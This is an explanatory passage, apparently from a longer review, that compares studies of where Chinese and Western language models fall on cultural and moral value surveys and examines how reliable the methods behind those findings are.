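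Tunguz also notes that GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are at almost the same point on the map, although OpenAI is in San Francisco and DeepSeek is in Hangzhou. DeepSeek's R1 and V4 Flash, however, are at opposite ends of the secular axis. He concludes that a model's training and later tuning are a better guide to its position than the lab it comes from.

The near-match between GPT-4o and R1 is the weaker example. Twenty-five models make 300 pairs, and some pairs from different countries would be close even if origin had a moderate effect. The gap between the DeepSeek models is stronger evidence because it shows how much a position can change while the developer stays the same. Nguyen and Ahmad, a different team testing different models, reported a similar split between small and large Qwen models in their table.

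According to Newstream, a DeepSeek model was also the most secular of the 25, but the popular GPT models were more secular than Japan, the most secular country on the chart. A score above Japan's therefore doesn't distinguish Chinese models from American ones, and DeepSeek's result alone doesn't show an influence of Chinese values, even though China is in the map's most secular zone.

The accounts are harder to reconcile on Grok, the model family from Elon Musk's xAI. Tunguz calls it a traditional outlier. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post with excerpts from the article, describes Grok as strongly self-expressive but more traditional than nearly all countries. Il Post says that none of the models reflects the values of Latin America or Africa, where the most traditional countries are. These accounts are compatible if Grok is low on the map (traditional)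 and far to the right (self-expressive), a combination that few countries have. Grok is therefore further from most other American models than some Chinese models are, at least on the secular axis.

Most of the 25 models on the chart can fairly be described as nearest to the West, but not as inside it. *Measuring the social, ethical, and political values of different AI models*, a Condensed concepts blog post about the chart, observes that the models are far from almost everyone and that only a few are close to the English-speaking countries. The magazine, as quoted by Newstream, says the models are often more extreme than the average respondent in every country surveyed.

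### Smaller tests

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* compares a Chinese model, Qwen-3-4B, with two American models of similar size, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. When the researchers asked the survey questions directly, all three clustered towards the upper right of the map, the Western side. But forty percent of Qwen's answers were 5 or 6 out of 10, which looks more like avoiding the question than holding a view.

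A model that always chose the middle of the scale when rating the justifiability of homosexuality would look more tolerant than the average human, whatever its developer intended. The average survey respondent answers 3.58, well below the midpoint of 5.5, so a model that answers 5.5 scores (5.5 − 3.58) / 3.21 = +0.60 on that item and moves to the right on the map.

To avoid such answers, the researchers replaced the survey questions with 600 everyday dilemmas and used half of them for testing. In one, a company is considering replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support or oppose the change. Each dilemma has only two options, so a model could not choose the middle of a scale. All three models scored further towards secular and self-expression values than they had on the survey questions. This is evidence against the idea that Qwen's cautious answers conceal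 values closer to those of the Chinese public.

Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote the first drafts of the dilemmas in English, so an American model helped decide what counts as a secular or traditional choice. The researchers chose the final set by hand. Two people and another language model checked the 300 test dilemmas for relevance, neutrality and realism, and nearly all passed. The researchers also gave 65 people in Vietnam both the survey questions and matching dilemmas. Their answers to the questions and the dilemmas agreed to a statistically significant degree for six of the ten map items. For the other four, it is less certain that the dilemmas measure the same thing as the survey.

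Rajesh's Princeton senior thesis, *Prompt and Prejudice* (April 2026), compared eight models with eight countries on the same map and found that the models' default positions covered a much smaller area. The abstract doesn't name the models, so the result isn't evidence on whether Chinese and Western models differ. In Nguyen and Ahmad's table, by contrast, the models are up to 5.7 units apart on the secular axis, and two are above every country on the chart. The choice of models may explain this difference, since the two highest in that table are among the smallest in the panel.

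### Which families have a position

The table below separates models with published coordinates from those that appear only on a chart in *The Economist* or the scenario study.

| Family | Developer origin | Published coordinates | On a chart only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | China | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 3B and 7B | Qwen 3.6 Flash, Qwen-3-4B |
| DeepSeek | China | None known | R1, V4 Flash |
| Yi | China | Yi-6B | None known |
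| ERNIE | China | None known | None known |
| GLM | China | None known | None known |
| Kimi | China | None known | None known |
| GPT | United States | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | Other GPT models |
| Claude | United States | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Version not reported |
| Gemini, Gemma | United States | Gemma2-2B | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma-3-4B |
| Llama | United States | None known | Llama-3.2-3B |
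| Phi | United States | Phi3-Mini | None known |
| Grok | United States | None known | Grok 4.2 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral-7B | Version not reported |

Baidu's ERNIE, Zhipu AI's GLM and Moonshot AI's Kimi have no known position on the map. *The Economist* may have included some of them among its 25 models, but none of the accounts of its chart mentions them.

*LLM-GLOBE* (2024) used questions from GLOBE, a cross-national study of managers' values and leadership, to compare GLM-4, ERNIE 3.5, ERNIE 4.0 and Qwen-14B with four American models. GLOBE has its own nine dimensions, and its scores don't convert into coordinates on the Inglehart–Welzel map.

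The results also show a problem with rating scales that would affect any future placement of these models. On seven of the nine dimensions the Chinese models came in the same order, with GLM-4 giving the highest ratings, followed by ERNIE 4.0, ERNIE 3.5 and Qwen-14B. Claude gave the highest ratings of the American models on six of the nine. A model that rates most statements highly may simply tend to choose high numbers. On the cultural map this tendency would push a model in conflicting directions, because a high number means more self-expression on the homosexuality item but more traditional values on the item about God.

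Few studies also cover the newest models. Qwen2.5 is at least one generation behind Qwen 3.6, and Nguyen and Ahmad's Chinese models are all small. The most recent models tested on the map items are the four in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, which include Qwen3.6-Plus. But even that study's baseline prompt, which names no country or year, asks the models to estimate how "a population of adults" would answer, so their positions can't be compared with those of models that answer as respondents.

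Most of the evidence about Chinese models comes from Qwen. Three of Nguyen and Ahmad's four Chinese models are Qwen models, and Qwen is the only Chinese family in both the scenario study and *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*. One likely reason is that anyone can download many Qwen models and run them without going through the company. Yi and DeepSeek have landed in the same half of the map, but this is based on only one Yi model and two identified DeepSeek models.

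## The view that Chinese-built models share the Western position

Some researchers argue that a model's values depend very little on whether a Chinese or an American company built it. Models' positions on the cultural map fit this view, but most of the Chinese positions come from Qwen models. The best support comes from a broader study that doesn't use the map, *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025). *Made-in China, Thinking in America* compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries. Before this study, nearly all the evidence that models lean towards Western values came from American models.

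### Twenty models and two questionnaires

| Developer origin | Models |
|---|---|
| China | Baichuan2-13B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE-4.5, GLM-4-Plus, Kimi 1.5, Kimi K2, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, Yi-34B |
| United States | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick |

The selection includes ERNIE, GLM and Kimi, three families with no known position on the map. Its Qwen models are also much larger than the ones with published coordinates.

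The paper's table of models wrongly lists Baichuan2 under Baidu, the company that makes ERNIE. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Baichuan 2*, give their affiliation as Baichuan Inc., a separate company. The mistake doesn't affect the results, because the comparison depends only on the developer's country. With the correction, the ten Chinese models come from seven companies instead of six, and ERNIE-4.5 is the only one from Baidu.

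Haslett and colleagues took 19 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. Each asks how justifiable an action is, such as divorce, euthanasia, casual sex, the death penalty or terrorism, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The researchers chose this block because all 19 questions use the same wording and scale, and because people in China had answered them. Some other parts of the survey, including questions on political regimes, have no Chinese answers.

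The human answers came from 2,808 people in China and 2,357 in the United States. According to the survey's data files, the interviews took place in 2018 in China and 2017 in the United States, so the answers were seven or eight years old when the study appeared. Opinion in either country may have changed since.

The other questionnaire was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0, which has 36 statements such as "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country". Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them. The statements cover six areas of moral concern: care, equality, proportionality (rewards that match effort), loyalty, authority and purity. The comparison group was 517 Chinese and 515 American participants from earlier research.

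Each model answered both questionnaires in English and in Chinese. In each language, the prompt gave the model Chinese nationality, American nationality or none, for a total of six conditions. The researchers ran each condition 20 times and averaged the answers to each question. The 19 survey questions alone produced 2,280 answers per model.

### How cosine similarity works

To measure with a single number how closely a model's 19 answers resemble one person's, Haslett and colleagues first standardised each set of answers by subtracting the respondent's own average and dividing by the respondent's own standard deviation. Researchers who make the cultural map instead standardise each answer against those of all survey respondents.

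They then treated the 19 numbers as an arrow in 19-dimensional space. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It equals the sum of the products of the two respondents' answers to each question, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. When each set of answers averages zero, as here, it equals the ordinary correlation.

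An invented example with three questions shows the steps. The figures in brackets are the answers minus the respondent's own average. The example doesn't include dividing by the standard deviation because that wouldn't change the angle.

| Action | Model | Respondent A | Respondent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 7 (+2) | 9 (+3) | 2 (−1) |
| Divorce | 6 (+1) | 8 (+2) | 5 (+2) |
| Claiming benefits illegally | 2 (−3) | 1 (−5) | 2 (−1) |

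For respondent A, the products add up to 6 + 2 + 15 = 23. The arrows have lengths √14 and √38, so the similarity is 23 / (3.74 × 6.16) = 0.997. For respondent B, the products add up to 3 and the similarity is 0.33. The model is therefore much more like A, although it shares no answers with A and one with B.

If the model had answered one point higher on every question, both similarities would have stayed the same. This is useful because some models tend to give high numbers regardless of the question, as the *LLM-GLOBE* results suggest. But it also removes information that the map uses, since a model that is stricter than another about all 19 actions can have the same similarity to American respondents but would get a different position on the map. The study therefore compares which actions people and models rate as more acceptable than others, and leaves out how permissive they are overall.

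### The pull towards American respondents

All the models resembled Americans more than they resembled Chinese people. Using a regression on the survey questions, Haslett and colleagues estimated that the models' similarity score was 0.30 lower with Chinese respondents than with Americans.

This gap differed little by where the developer was based. The coefficient for that difference was 0.03, a tenth of the gap itself, so the gap was about 0.315 for the average American model and 0.285 for the average Chinese one. Chinese models were slightly closer to the Chinese public than American models were, but they still resembled Americans far more than the Chinese public.

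The researchers compared Chinese respondents with answers the models had given in Chinese, which favored the Chinese models. The average answers of Chinese respondents were closer to those of individual Chinese people than to those of individual Americans, so the 19 questions do capture a Chinese pattern of answers, which models from Chinese companies don't reproduce.

Haslett and colleagues then measured how much it helps when a feature of the test matches a respondent's nationality. For a Chinese respondent, the matching features are a Chinese prompt, an instruction to answer as a Chinese national, and a Chinese developer.

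| Congruent feature | Gain in similarity, World Values Survey | Gain in similarity, Moral Foundations Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt language | 0.042 | 0.017 |
| Nationality given in the prompt | 0.038 | 0.014 |
| Developer origin | 0.008 | 0.004 |

On the survey questions, matching the language or the stated nationality each improved the fit with a country's public about five times as much as matching the developer's country. Writing in Chinese therefore shifts the answers towards the Chinese public more than switching to a Chinese model does.

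These coefficients give a rough estimate of the combined effect of all three features. Changing the prompt from English to Chinese moves the answers closer to Chinese respondents and further from Americans, so the gap narrows by twice the coefficient, or 0.084. The same calculation gives 0.076 for changing the stated nationality and 0.016 for changing the developer. The three reinforce one another slightly, which narrows the gap by another 0.016. If the average gap is 0.30, an American model answering in English as an American would have a gap of about 0.40, and a Chinese model answering in Chinese as a Chinese national would have one of about 0.20. The estimate combines two analyses that cover slightly different sets of models.

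Haslett and colleagues describe the effect of these changes as slight. That description fits each change alone better than all three together, which would halve the gap. Even with the most Chinese combination in the study, the models remain closer to Americans, and developer origin accounts for less than a tenth of the improvement.

The results don't show that Chinese models are consistently better at imitating Chinese people, though their makers presumably know that public best. Giving a model a nationality worked slightly better on the survey questions when that nationality was not the developer's own, but the reverse was true on the moral questionnaire.

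### The questions behind the result

To find out which questions produced the gap, the researchers removed one question at a time and recalculated the similarities. Removing any one of six questions narrowed the gap by a statistically significant amount.

| Action | Reduction in the gap when removed | Who finds it more justifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 0.028 | Americans |
| Corporal punishment | 0.025 | Chinese respondents |
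| Casual sex | 0.019 | Americans |
| Claiming government benefits illegally | 0.018 | Chinese respondents |
| Abortion | 0.008 | Americans |
| Divorce | 0.007 | Americans |

The models leaned towards the American answer on all six questions. The question that the paper labels "corporal punishment" appears in the survey's data file for China as "Parents beating children", so it concerns discipline at home, not punishment by schools or courts.

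No single question explains much of the result. The gap in this analysis was 0.278 with every question included, and removing the most influential question, on homosexuality, reduced it by only a tenth. This is good evidence that the American lean isn't just about attitudes to sex. The models' answers are also closer to Americans' on how parents treat children and on cheating the welfare system.

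Chinese and American models differed in how much they contributed to the gap only on the question about homosexuality. Relative to the other 18 actions, Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did, the opposite of what one would expect if Chinese developers had passed on the Chinese public's attitudes. This fits Qwen 3.6 Flash's place at the self-expression end of the chart that Tunguz reproduced. But the difference is small and comes from only 15 models, so one or two of them could have produced it.

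The moral questionnaire gave a similar overall result. The models were closer to Americans than to Chinese participants by 0.175, and there was no detectable difference between Chinese and American models. The care statements contributed most to this gap, and removing them reduced it by 0.056, or about a third. Americans and models both rated these statements higher than any other group, while Chinese participants gave them only average ratings. Removing the authority or loyalty statements widened the gap, so the models' answers to those statements had been bringing them closer to Chinese participants.

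The moral questionnaire is harder to interpret, because even the average answers of Chinese participants resembled individual Americans slightly more than individual Chinese people. The likely reason is that Americans' answers follow a common pattern more closely, which makes them easier for any set of answers to match. Haslett and colleagues checked whether this could explain the result, and found that each of the 20 models leaned towards Americans substantially more than the Chinese average did. Some of the 0.175 may still come from this difference between the two populations, so the survey questions are better evidence.

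### What the study can say about the map

Only two of the 19 questions, those on homosexuality and abortion, are map items. Together they account for about an eighth of the gap, if the effects of removing each one can be added. The study has no data on how the models answer the other eight items. A Chinese model's answers could match American views on divorce and parental discipline and still show less trust in people or more national pride. Evidence on those eight items has to come from studies that include all ten, such as Nguyen and Ahmad's, in which all four Chinese models fell on the self-expression side.

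The comparison also includes only two countries, the United States and China. A model that is closer to the United States could be anywhere on the American side of a line midway between the two on the map. Sweden is probably on that side, and so are many countries that have little in common with either. Calling the models "American", as the paper's title does, is therefore more specific than the evidence allows. They might resemble Swedes or Australians more than Americans, but Haslett and colleagues had no Swedish or Australian respondents to compare them with.

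Refusals are a further problem. Five models (Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Baidu's ERNIE-4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) declined to answer at least one of the 19 questions in all 20 runs when the prompt gave them no nationality. The researchers left them out of the main survey comparison, leaving eight Chinese and seven American models. Baidu therefore has no model in that comparison, although the mistake in the paper's table makes it look as if Baichuan2 represents the company.

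The excluded models may not be typical. One of the questions they refused was whether abortion is justifiable, which is both a map item and one of the six questions that separate Chinese from American respondents. If Baidu trained ERNIE to avoid such subjects, the refusal reflects the developer's choices, and excluding the model hides that. However, three American models also refused, so refusal isn't specific to Chinese models.

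The researchers recovered some of this evidence by including a nationality in the prompt. ERNIE-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o then answered all the questions, and they had to leave out only DeepSeek-V2-Lite, GPT-4 and Yi-34B. Repeating the question-by-question analysis on these answers produced the same pattern, so the refusals are unlikely to have created the overall result. However, a model answering as a Chinese or American national isn't giving its default view.

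The small effect of developer origin is also less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. The regression treats every pairing of a person with a model as an observation, for more than 77,000 pairs in the main survey comparison. But the relevant sample for comparing Chinese and American models is only 15 models, several from the same company. With so few, an origin effect of 0.03 could easily have come out at zero or somewhat larger. The shared lean towards Americans is much more certain because it appears consistently across models.

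Developer origin could matter more on subjects that the 19 questions leave out. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared moral ratings from DeepSeek and four Western models. In Mandarin, all the models leaned towards a Western baseline, which is consistent with Haslett and colleagues' findings. But DeepSeek diverged modestly from the Western models on Mandarin scenarios involving institutions, such as those about corruption or governance, which the researchers attribute to content moderation. Haslett and colleagues could not have tested their models against the Chinese public on some political questions, because the World Values Survey has no Chinese answers to them.

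### Eight models on Hofstede's survey

A smaller study reached a similar conclusion with a different questionnaire, the Values Survey Module 2013. This is the current questionnaire of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch researcher who compared national cultures on six dimensions, such as individualism and power distance (the extent to which people accept unequal power). Its 24 questions cover subjects such as the ideal job, free time and relations with a boss.

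In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) put these questions to eight models, including two from DeepSeek. They asked each model to answer as an average person, with or without naming a country, and collected 50 sets of answers per condition at the highest temperature setting. They then calculated the six scores and added up the differences from each country's published scores. They call a total below about 90 points, an average of 15 per dimension, strong alignment with that country.

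| Model | Distance from the United States, no country named | Distance from China, no country named | Distance from China, answering as a person from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52 | 258 | 180 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 237 | 181 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98 | 314 | 189 |
| GPT-4.1 | 108 | 223 | 185 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 114 | 161 | 135 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 181 | 145 | 170 |
| Mistral Large | 192 | 218 | 171 |
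| GPT-4 | 195 | 121 | 175 |

When the prompt named no country, five of the eight models were closest to the United States among the six countries tested. The two DeepSeek models were the furthest from China, and DeepSeek-V3.1 was the closest to the United States. They also had the two highest individualism scores. None of the eight aligned strongly with China, even when the prompt asked for answers from a person in China. Luther and Brown conclude that a model's alignment reflects its training data and not its country of origin, although they didn't examine or vary any training data.

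At face value, this result is more striking than that of Haslett and colleagues, because the Chinese models resembled China the least, but the measurements are much weaker. The formulas multiply the differences between answers by 25 to 40, so a one-step change in a model's average answer to one question, on the five-point scale, changes a dimension by 25 to 40 points. Three such changes can create or remove a strong alignment. DeepSeek-V3's power distance score of 16.6 is the constant that the formula adds, because the model's answers to the four questions cancelled out.

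Some of the distances are also hard to believe. GPT-5 was 84 points from China when answering as a person from Iran, close enough to count as strong alignment, but 181 points away when answering as a person from China. DeepSeek-V3.1 was further from the United States when answering as an American than when given no nationality.

The survey has similar problems when people take it. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, tested three of the six scales on 22,863 people, mostly students, in 57 countries. Country scores from the current questionnaire correlated at only 0.17 to 0.28 with the published ones. Answers to questions that measure the same thing should vary together, but within each scale they did not. On the usual test of this, where 0.70 is acceptable, individualism scored 0.04, indulgence 0.31 and power distance −0.71. A new sample of people in China might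 therefore also land far from China's published scores.

Luther and Brown compared their models with Hofstede's published scores, although he had warned in 2013 against comparing new groups with them. When groups differed only in nationality, he expected his survey to reproduce the differences between countries, but not the scores themselves. Geert Hofstede BV requires such matched comparisons for academic use of the survey, according to its *Values Survey Module* page.

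Comparing the models with one another avoids this problem because they all answered the same questions under the same instructions. Based on the scores Luther and Brown report for prompts that don't name a country, DeepSeek-V3 is 102 points from DeepSeek-V3.1 and 97 from OpenAI's GPT-5. The two Chinese models therefore don't form a separate group on this survey, although two models from one company can't show what is typical of Chinese developers.

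## The view that a model's country of origin leaves a mark

Some researchers have found differences between Chinese and Western models that match differences between the two publics. None of them used the ten map items, so their results are relevant to the map only where their questions overlap with one of its axes. The differences are small on questions about hierarchy, duty and gender, and much larger on political subjects such as Taiwan, which the map doesn't cover.

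### Debate statements on hierarchy and freedom

Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim for an effect of origin. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, they conclude that models reflect the values of the countries that developed them. They tested GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B from the United States, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-72B from China. Like Luther and Brown, they used Hofstede's six dimensions, but they replaced his questionnaire with claims people had debated on the website Kialo. People are more likely to raise such claims with a chatbot than to give it a survey.

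The researchers collected 1,534 debates and dropped those with fewer than three votes, which left 776. The four models then judged, in English and in Chinese, which dimensions each statement was relevant to. The researchers kept a statement for a dimension if at least four of the eight judgments were that it was relevant, and 281 statements passed. The models also scored, from −2 to +2, what agreeing with a statement would imply on a dimension. For example, agreeing that organ donation should be mandatory scores −2 on individualism, and disagreeing scores +2. Each model then weighed the arguments for and against every statement and said whether it agreed, five times in each language, and the researchers kept its most frequent answer.

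The researchers compared the American models' answers in English with the Chinese models' answers in Chinese, keeping only the statements on which the groups differed. On all six dimensions, the two groups of models differed in the same direction as the American and Chinese publics. American models generally agreed that unpaid internships should be banned, while Chinese models tended to disagree, which the researchers interpreted as greater acceptance of hierarchy. The American models also supported a right to decide when and how to die, which the Chinese models rejected.

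Leaving out the shared answers makes the gap look much larger than it is. Suppose two groups both score +1 on 90 of 100 statements and take opposite sides on the other ten, with the American group scoring +1 on six and −1 on four. Over all 100 statements, the averages are 0.92 and 0.88, or 73 and 72 on the researchers' 0–100 scale. On the ten disputed statements alone, they are 0.2 and −0.2, or 55 and 45. The direction of the difference stays the same, but the gap grows from one point to ten.

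Negru and colleagues also report averages over all the relevant statements. These are the scores when every model answered in English:

| Dimension | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.22 | −0.07 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Achievement | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.65 | 0.00 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.74 |
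| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.18 |
| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.61 |

The Chinese models' average differs from the American average in the expected direction on five dimensions, and the two are equal on long-term orientation. This is some support for an effect of origin, and prompt language can't explain the differences because all four models answered in English. But no gap exceeds 0.17 on a scale four units wide.

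The individual models' scores also fall into two pairs, each with one American and one Chinese model. If we add up the differences on the six dimensions, GPT-4.1 is 0.81 from Qwen2.5, and Llama 3 is 0.75 from DeepSeek-R1. The two Chinese models are 3.08 apart and the two American ones 2.88.

DeepSeek often resembled the American models. When it answered in Chinese, it had a low power distance score and the highest indulgence score of the four, whereas Qwen's scores fitted those of the Chinese public on every dimension. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek's developers may have had international users in mind, or that both models reflect valid sides of Chinese culture, with Qwen closer to Confucian hierarchy and DeepSeek to socialist equality. The second explanation makes it hard to test whether a model's country of origin leaves a mark, because accepting hierarchy and rejecting it would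 both count as Chinese.

De Bie and colleagues found the opposite split between Chinese models, with Qwen the more internationally oriented, according to PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*. In The Economist's test, a newer Qwen model also fell beyond Sweden on the map. The studies used different questions and model versions, which may account for the disagreement. Still, if the country itself left the mark, we would expect it in both companies' models, rather than in Qwen in one study and in other Chinese models in another.

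The scoring has weaknesses too. The four models being tested also interpreted the test's statements. Four people checked a sample of these interpretations and confirmed about 95 percent of the judgments on relevance, but the researchers describe these reviewers as coming from the United States, the European Union and Eastern Europe. No Chinese speaker checked the Google translations of the statements. Some interpretations are debatable, such as treating a preference for keeping Britain in the EU over a hard Brexit as a sign of uncertainty avoidance.

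Individualism and indulgence are closest to the self-expression axis because they concern people's freedom to live as they choose. Power distance overlaps with the map's item on respect for authority, which is part of the secular axis, but this overlap doesn't let us predict a model's position. More respect for authority moves a respondent down the map, yet the Chinese public, which accepts hierarchy on Hofstede's measure, is near the top. A model that resembled China on power distance could therefore be further from China on the secular axis.

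### Ambition and following rules

DeepSeek differs more clearly from two American models on a different questionnaire. In *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Segerer (2025) gave DeepSeek R1, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 40 short descriptions of people, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. One describes someone who finds it important to be in charge and tell others what to do. Respondents rate how similar each person is to them on a scale from 1 to 6.

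Segerer expected a Chinese model to rate concern for other people's welfare (self-transcendence) higher and power and achievement (self-enhancement) lower. Only the second prediction held. DeepSeek gave lower ratings to descriptions of ambitious people than the other two models did, but all three rated descriptions of caring people highly, and DeepSeek's ratings did not stand out.

The size of this difference is very uncertain. The regression coefficient is −2.08, meaning DeepSeek's odds of giving a higher rating to an ambitious description were about an eighth of the odds predicted from its answers to other descriptions. The 95 percent interval runs from −5.28 to −0.10, or from about a two-hundredth to nine tenths of the predicted odds.

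DeepSeek's explanations suggest that its answers reflect an assumption that chatbots can't have ambitions, rather than Chinese culture. On one item, it wrote "As an AI, I don't have personal goals" and disclaimed any wish to impress others. Gemini also disclaimed a personal desire to impress, but chose "a little like me" on the grounds that its developers and users judge its performance. Segerer accepts that the result could come from either the training text or a design choice about the chatbot's role.

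ChatGPT gave the highest ratings in all four groups of values and DeepSeek gave the lowest in most of them, so rating habits may add to the difference. The study also has only one Chinese model, so it can't distinguish a Chinese trait from a DeepSeek trait. Smith School of Business' *The culture clash with AI bots*, an interview about a test of chatbots as they were in February 2025, gives a reason to suspect a DeepSeek trait. In that test, DeepSeek, the American model Claude and the French model Mistral emphasized following rules the most, while other chatbots put more emphasis on self-direction.

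None of the map's items measure power or achievement. The descriptions closest to the secular axis concern religion and tradition. Segerer groups these under conservation, and the three models' ratings for that group were fairly similar. Across conservation and openness to change together, the regression showed no clear difference between DeepSeek and Gemini (coefficient −0.38, interval −0.92 to 0.19). Segerer's result is therefore evidence that DeepSeek describes itself more modestly, but it gives little reason to expect a different position on the map.

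### Collectivism in ERNIE and GLM

ERNIE and GLM have no known positions on the map, so the main evidence about their values comes from tests that used other questions. These tests are old, and the companies have since released newer models.

The earliest of them, *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), compared ERNIE-Bot-turbo and ChatGLM2-6B, an early GLM model, with GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, entirely in Chinese. GPT-3.5 drafted everyday dilemmas from Chinese words for bad behaviour, and the researchers kept 472. Each dilemma had two options linked to different moral principles, so the models' choices produced a ranking of principles. The models also rated their certainty and defended their choices in two rounds of debate.

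The Chinese models favoured collectivist principles and the American ones favoured individualistic principles, as we would expect if origin had an effect. But Liu and colleagues also put the dilemmas to 30 Chinese university students, whose choices were closer to the American models' than to the Chinese models'. On this evidence, ERNIE and ChatGLM fit a common idea of Chinese values better than they fit these students' choices. Thirty students are too few, and too young and educated, to represent the Chinese public, so the comparison is weak evidence for either side.

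The models' abilities also differed. ERNIE judged 69 percent of the words for bad behaviour to be immoral, compared with 93 percent for GPT-3.5. When the researchers asked about the same words in negated form, ERNIE's judgments were consistent 53 percent of the time and GPT-3.5's 84 percent. Liu and colleagues describe the Chinese models as ambiguous in their moral choices, but some of that ambiguity may come from poor comprehension of the question.

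*LLM-GLOBE* provides better evidence for an effect of origin. The ratings it collected are unreliable because the models use the scale very differently, so the researchers also asked 900 open questions, such as whether to award bonuses on merit or give everyone in the same role the same amount. The four Chinese models answered in Chinese, and the four American ones (Claude, Gemini and two GPT models) answered in English. Four language models then scored the answers from 1 to 7, and the researchers combined their scores with a formula fitted to human ratings.

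The two groups differed significantly on seven of the nine dimensions. The last two columns give the results of the GLOBE survey of people, published in 2004.

| Dimension | Chinese models | American models | People in China | People in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance orientation | 4.37 | 4.53 | 5.67 | 6.14 |
| Institutional collectivism | 4.84 | 4.59 | 4.56 | 4.17 |
| In-group collectivism | 5.10 | 4.51 | 5.09 | 5.77 |
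| Gender egalitarianism | 6.23 | 6.83 | 3.68 | 5.06 |
| Assertiveness | 3.94 | 4.29 | 5.44 | 4.32 |
| Future orientation | 5.54 | 6.20 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Humane orientation | 5.27 | 6.29 | 5.32 | 5.53 |

On five of these dimensions, the models differ in the same direction as people in the two countries. The exceptions are in-group collectivism and assertiveness. One question was whether a professor should give a bonus point to each student who fills in a course evaluation or to the whole class if enough students do. All four American models chose the individual reward, while GLM-4, Qwen and ERNIE 3.5 chose the group reward.

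The jury consisted of two American and two Chinese models, but the scoring formula gives GPT-4 a weight of 0.62 and Claude 0.43, and gives ERNIE and Qwen almost none. The formula also subtracts 0.37 from the score of every answer in Chinese, an adjustment estimated from 144 answers. Without this adjustment, the difference in performance orientation would reverse and the difference in assertiveness would nearly vanish. The differences in gender egalitarianism, future orientation and humane orientation would shrink but keep their direction, and both differences in collectivism would grow.

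Gender egalitarianism is the dimension most relevant to the map, because views on gender roles correlate strongly with the map's axes even though they aren't among the ten items. The Chinese models scored 0.60 lower than the American ones, so the developer's country may well have left a mark here. But they scored 2.55 higher than people in China and only 1.17 higher than people in the United States, which puts them closer to the American public than to the Chinese one, as Haslett and colleagues later found on other questions.

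Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) also tested ERNIE, along with GPT, in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They measured whether a model's answers describe the self as independent or as bound up with other people (interdependent), and whether its reasoning is analytic (focused on separate objects and categories) or holistic (focused on context and relationships). For each measure they collected 100 answers in Chinese and 100 in English, according to National Law Review's *Generative AI's Hidden Cultural Tendencies*. Both models gave more interdependent and holistic answers in Chinese than in English, according to MIT Sloan, which led the study.

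This finding concerns the language of the prompt, not the developer's country. If ERNIE's Chinese origin had left a strong mark, we might expect it to remain interdependent when it answered in English, but it shifted in the same way as GPT. Han and Liu similarly report that answers from GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama to 260 World Values Survey questions clustered more by language than by model. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute that the tendencies Lu and colleagues describe are stable.

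Independence from other people is related to the self-expression axis, but analytic and holistic reasoning have no counterpart on either axis.

### DeepSeek on American voter questions

The Economist ran a second test with questions from the VOTER Survey, a regular poll of the American electorate, and placed the models on one economic and one social scale. Most models leaned left when asked in English. According to the article's text in Why Evolution Is True, DeepSeek V3.2 was the only socially conservative model, and all the others favoured affirmative action for women and minorities. Grok was as socially liberal as the rest but closer to the centre on economics.

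Here one Chinese model, a single version of DeepSeek, differs from the Western ones on a social question. But if the magazine used the same 25 models for both tests, the other Chinese models, including Qwen 3.6 Flash, were socially liberal by this measure.

The Washington Post got a different result when it tested six leading models. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek leaned furthest left, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Eighty percent of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93 percent of the time. The two results aren't strictly contradictory, because the Post looked at which arguments a model presented, while The Economist scored positions on set questions. DeepSeek may also be left-wing on some subjects and conservative on others. In The Economist's test, for example, it flatly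 disagreed that very rich people usually deserve their success.

The map isn't based on questions about affirmative action or economic policy. A model that is conservative by American voters' standards isn't necessarily traditional in the map's sense, which depends on subjects such as God, authority and national pride. DeepSeek's versions were also far apart on the secular axis in the magazine's own map test, so we can't infer from the voter result where V3.2 would fall.

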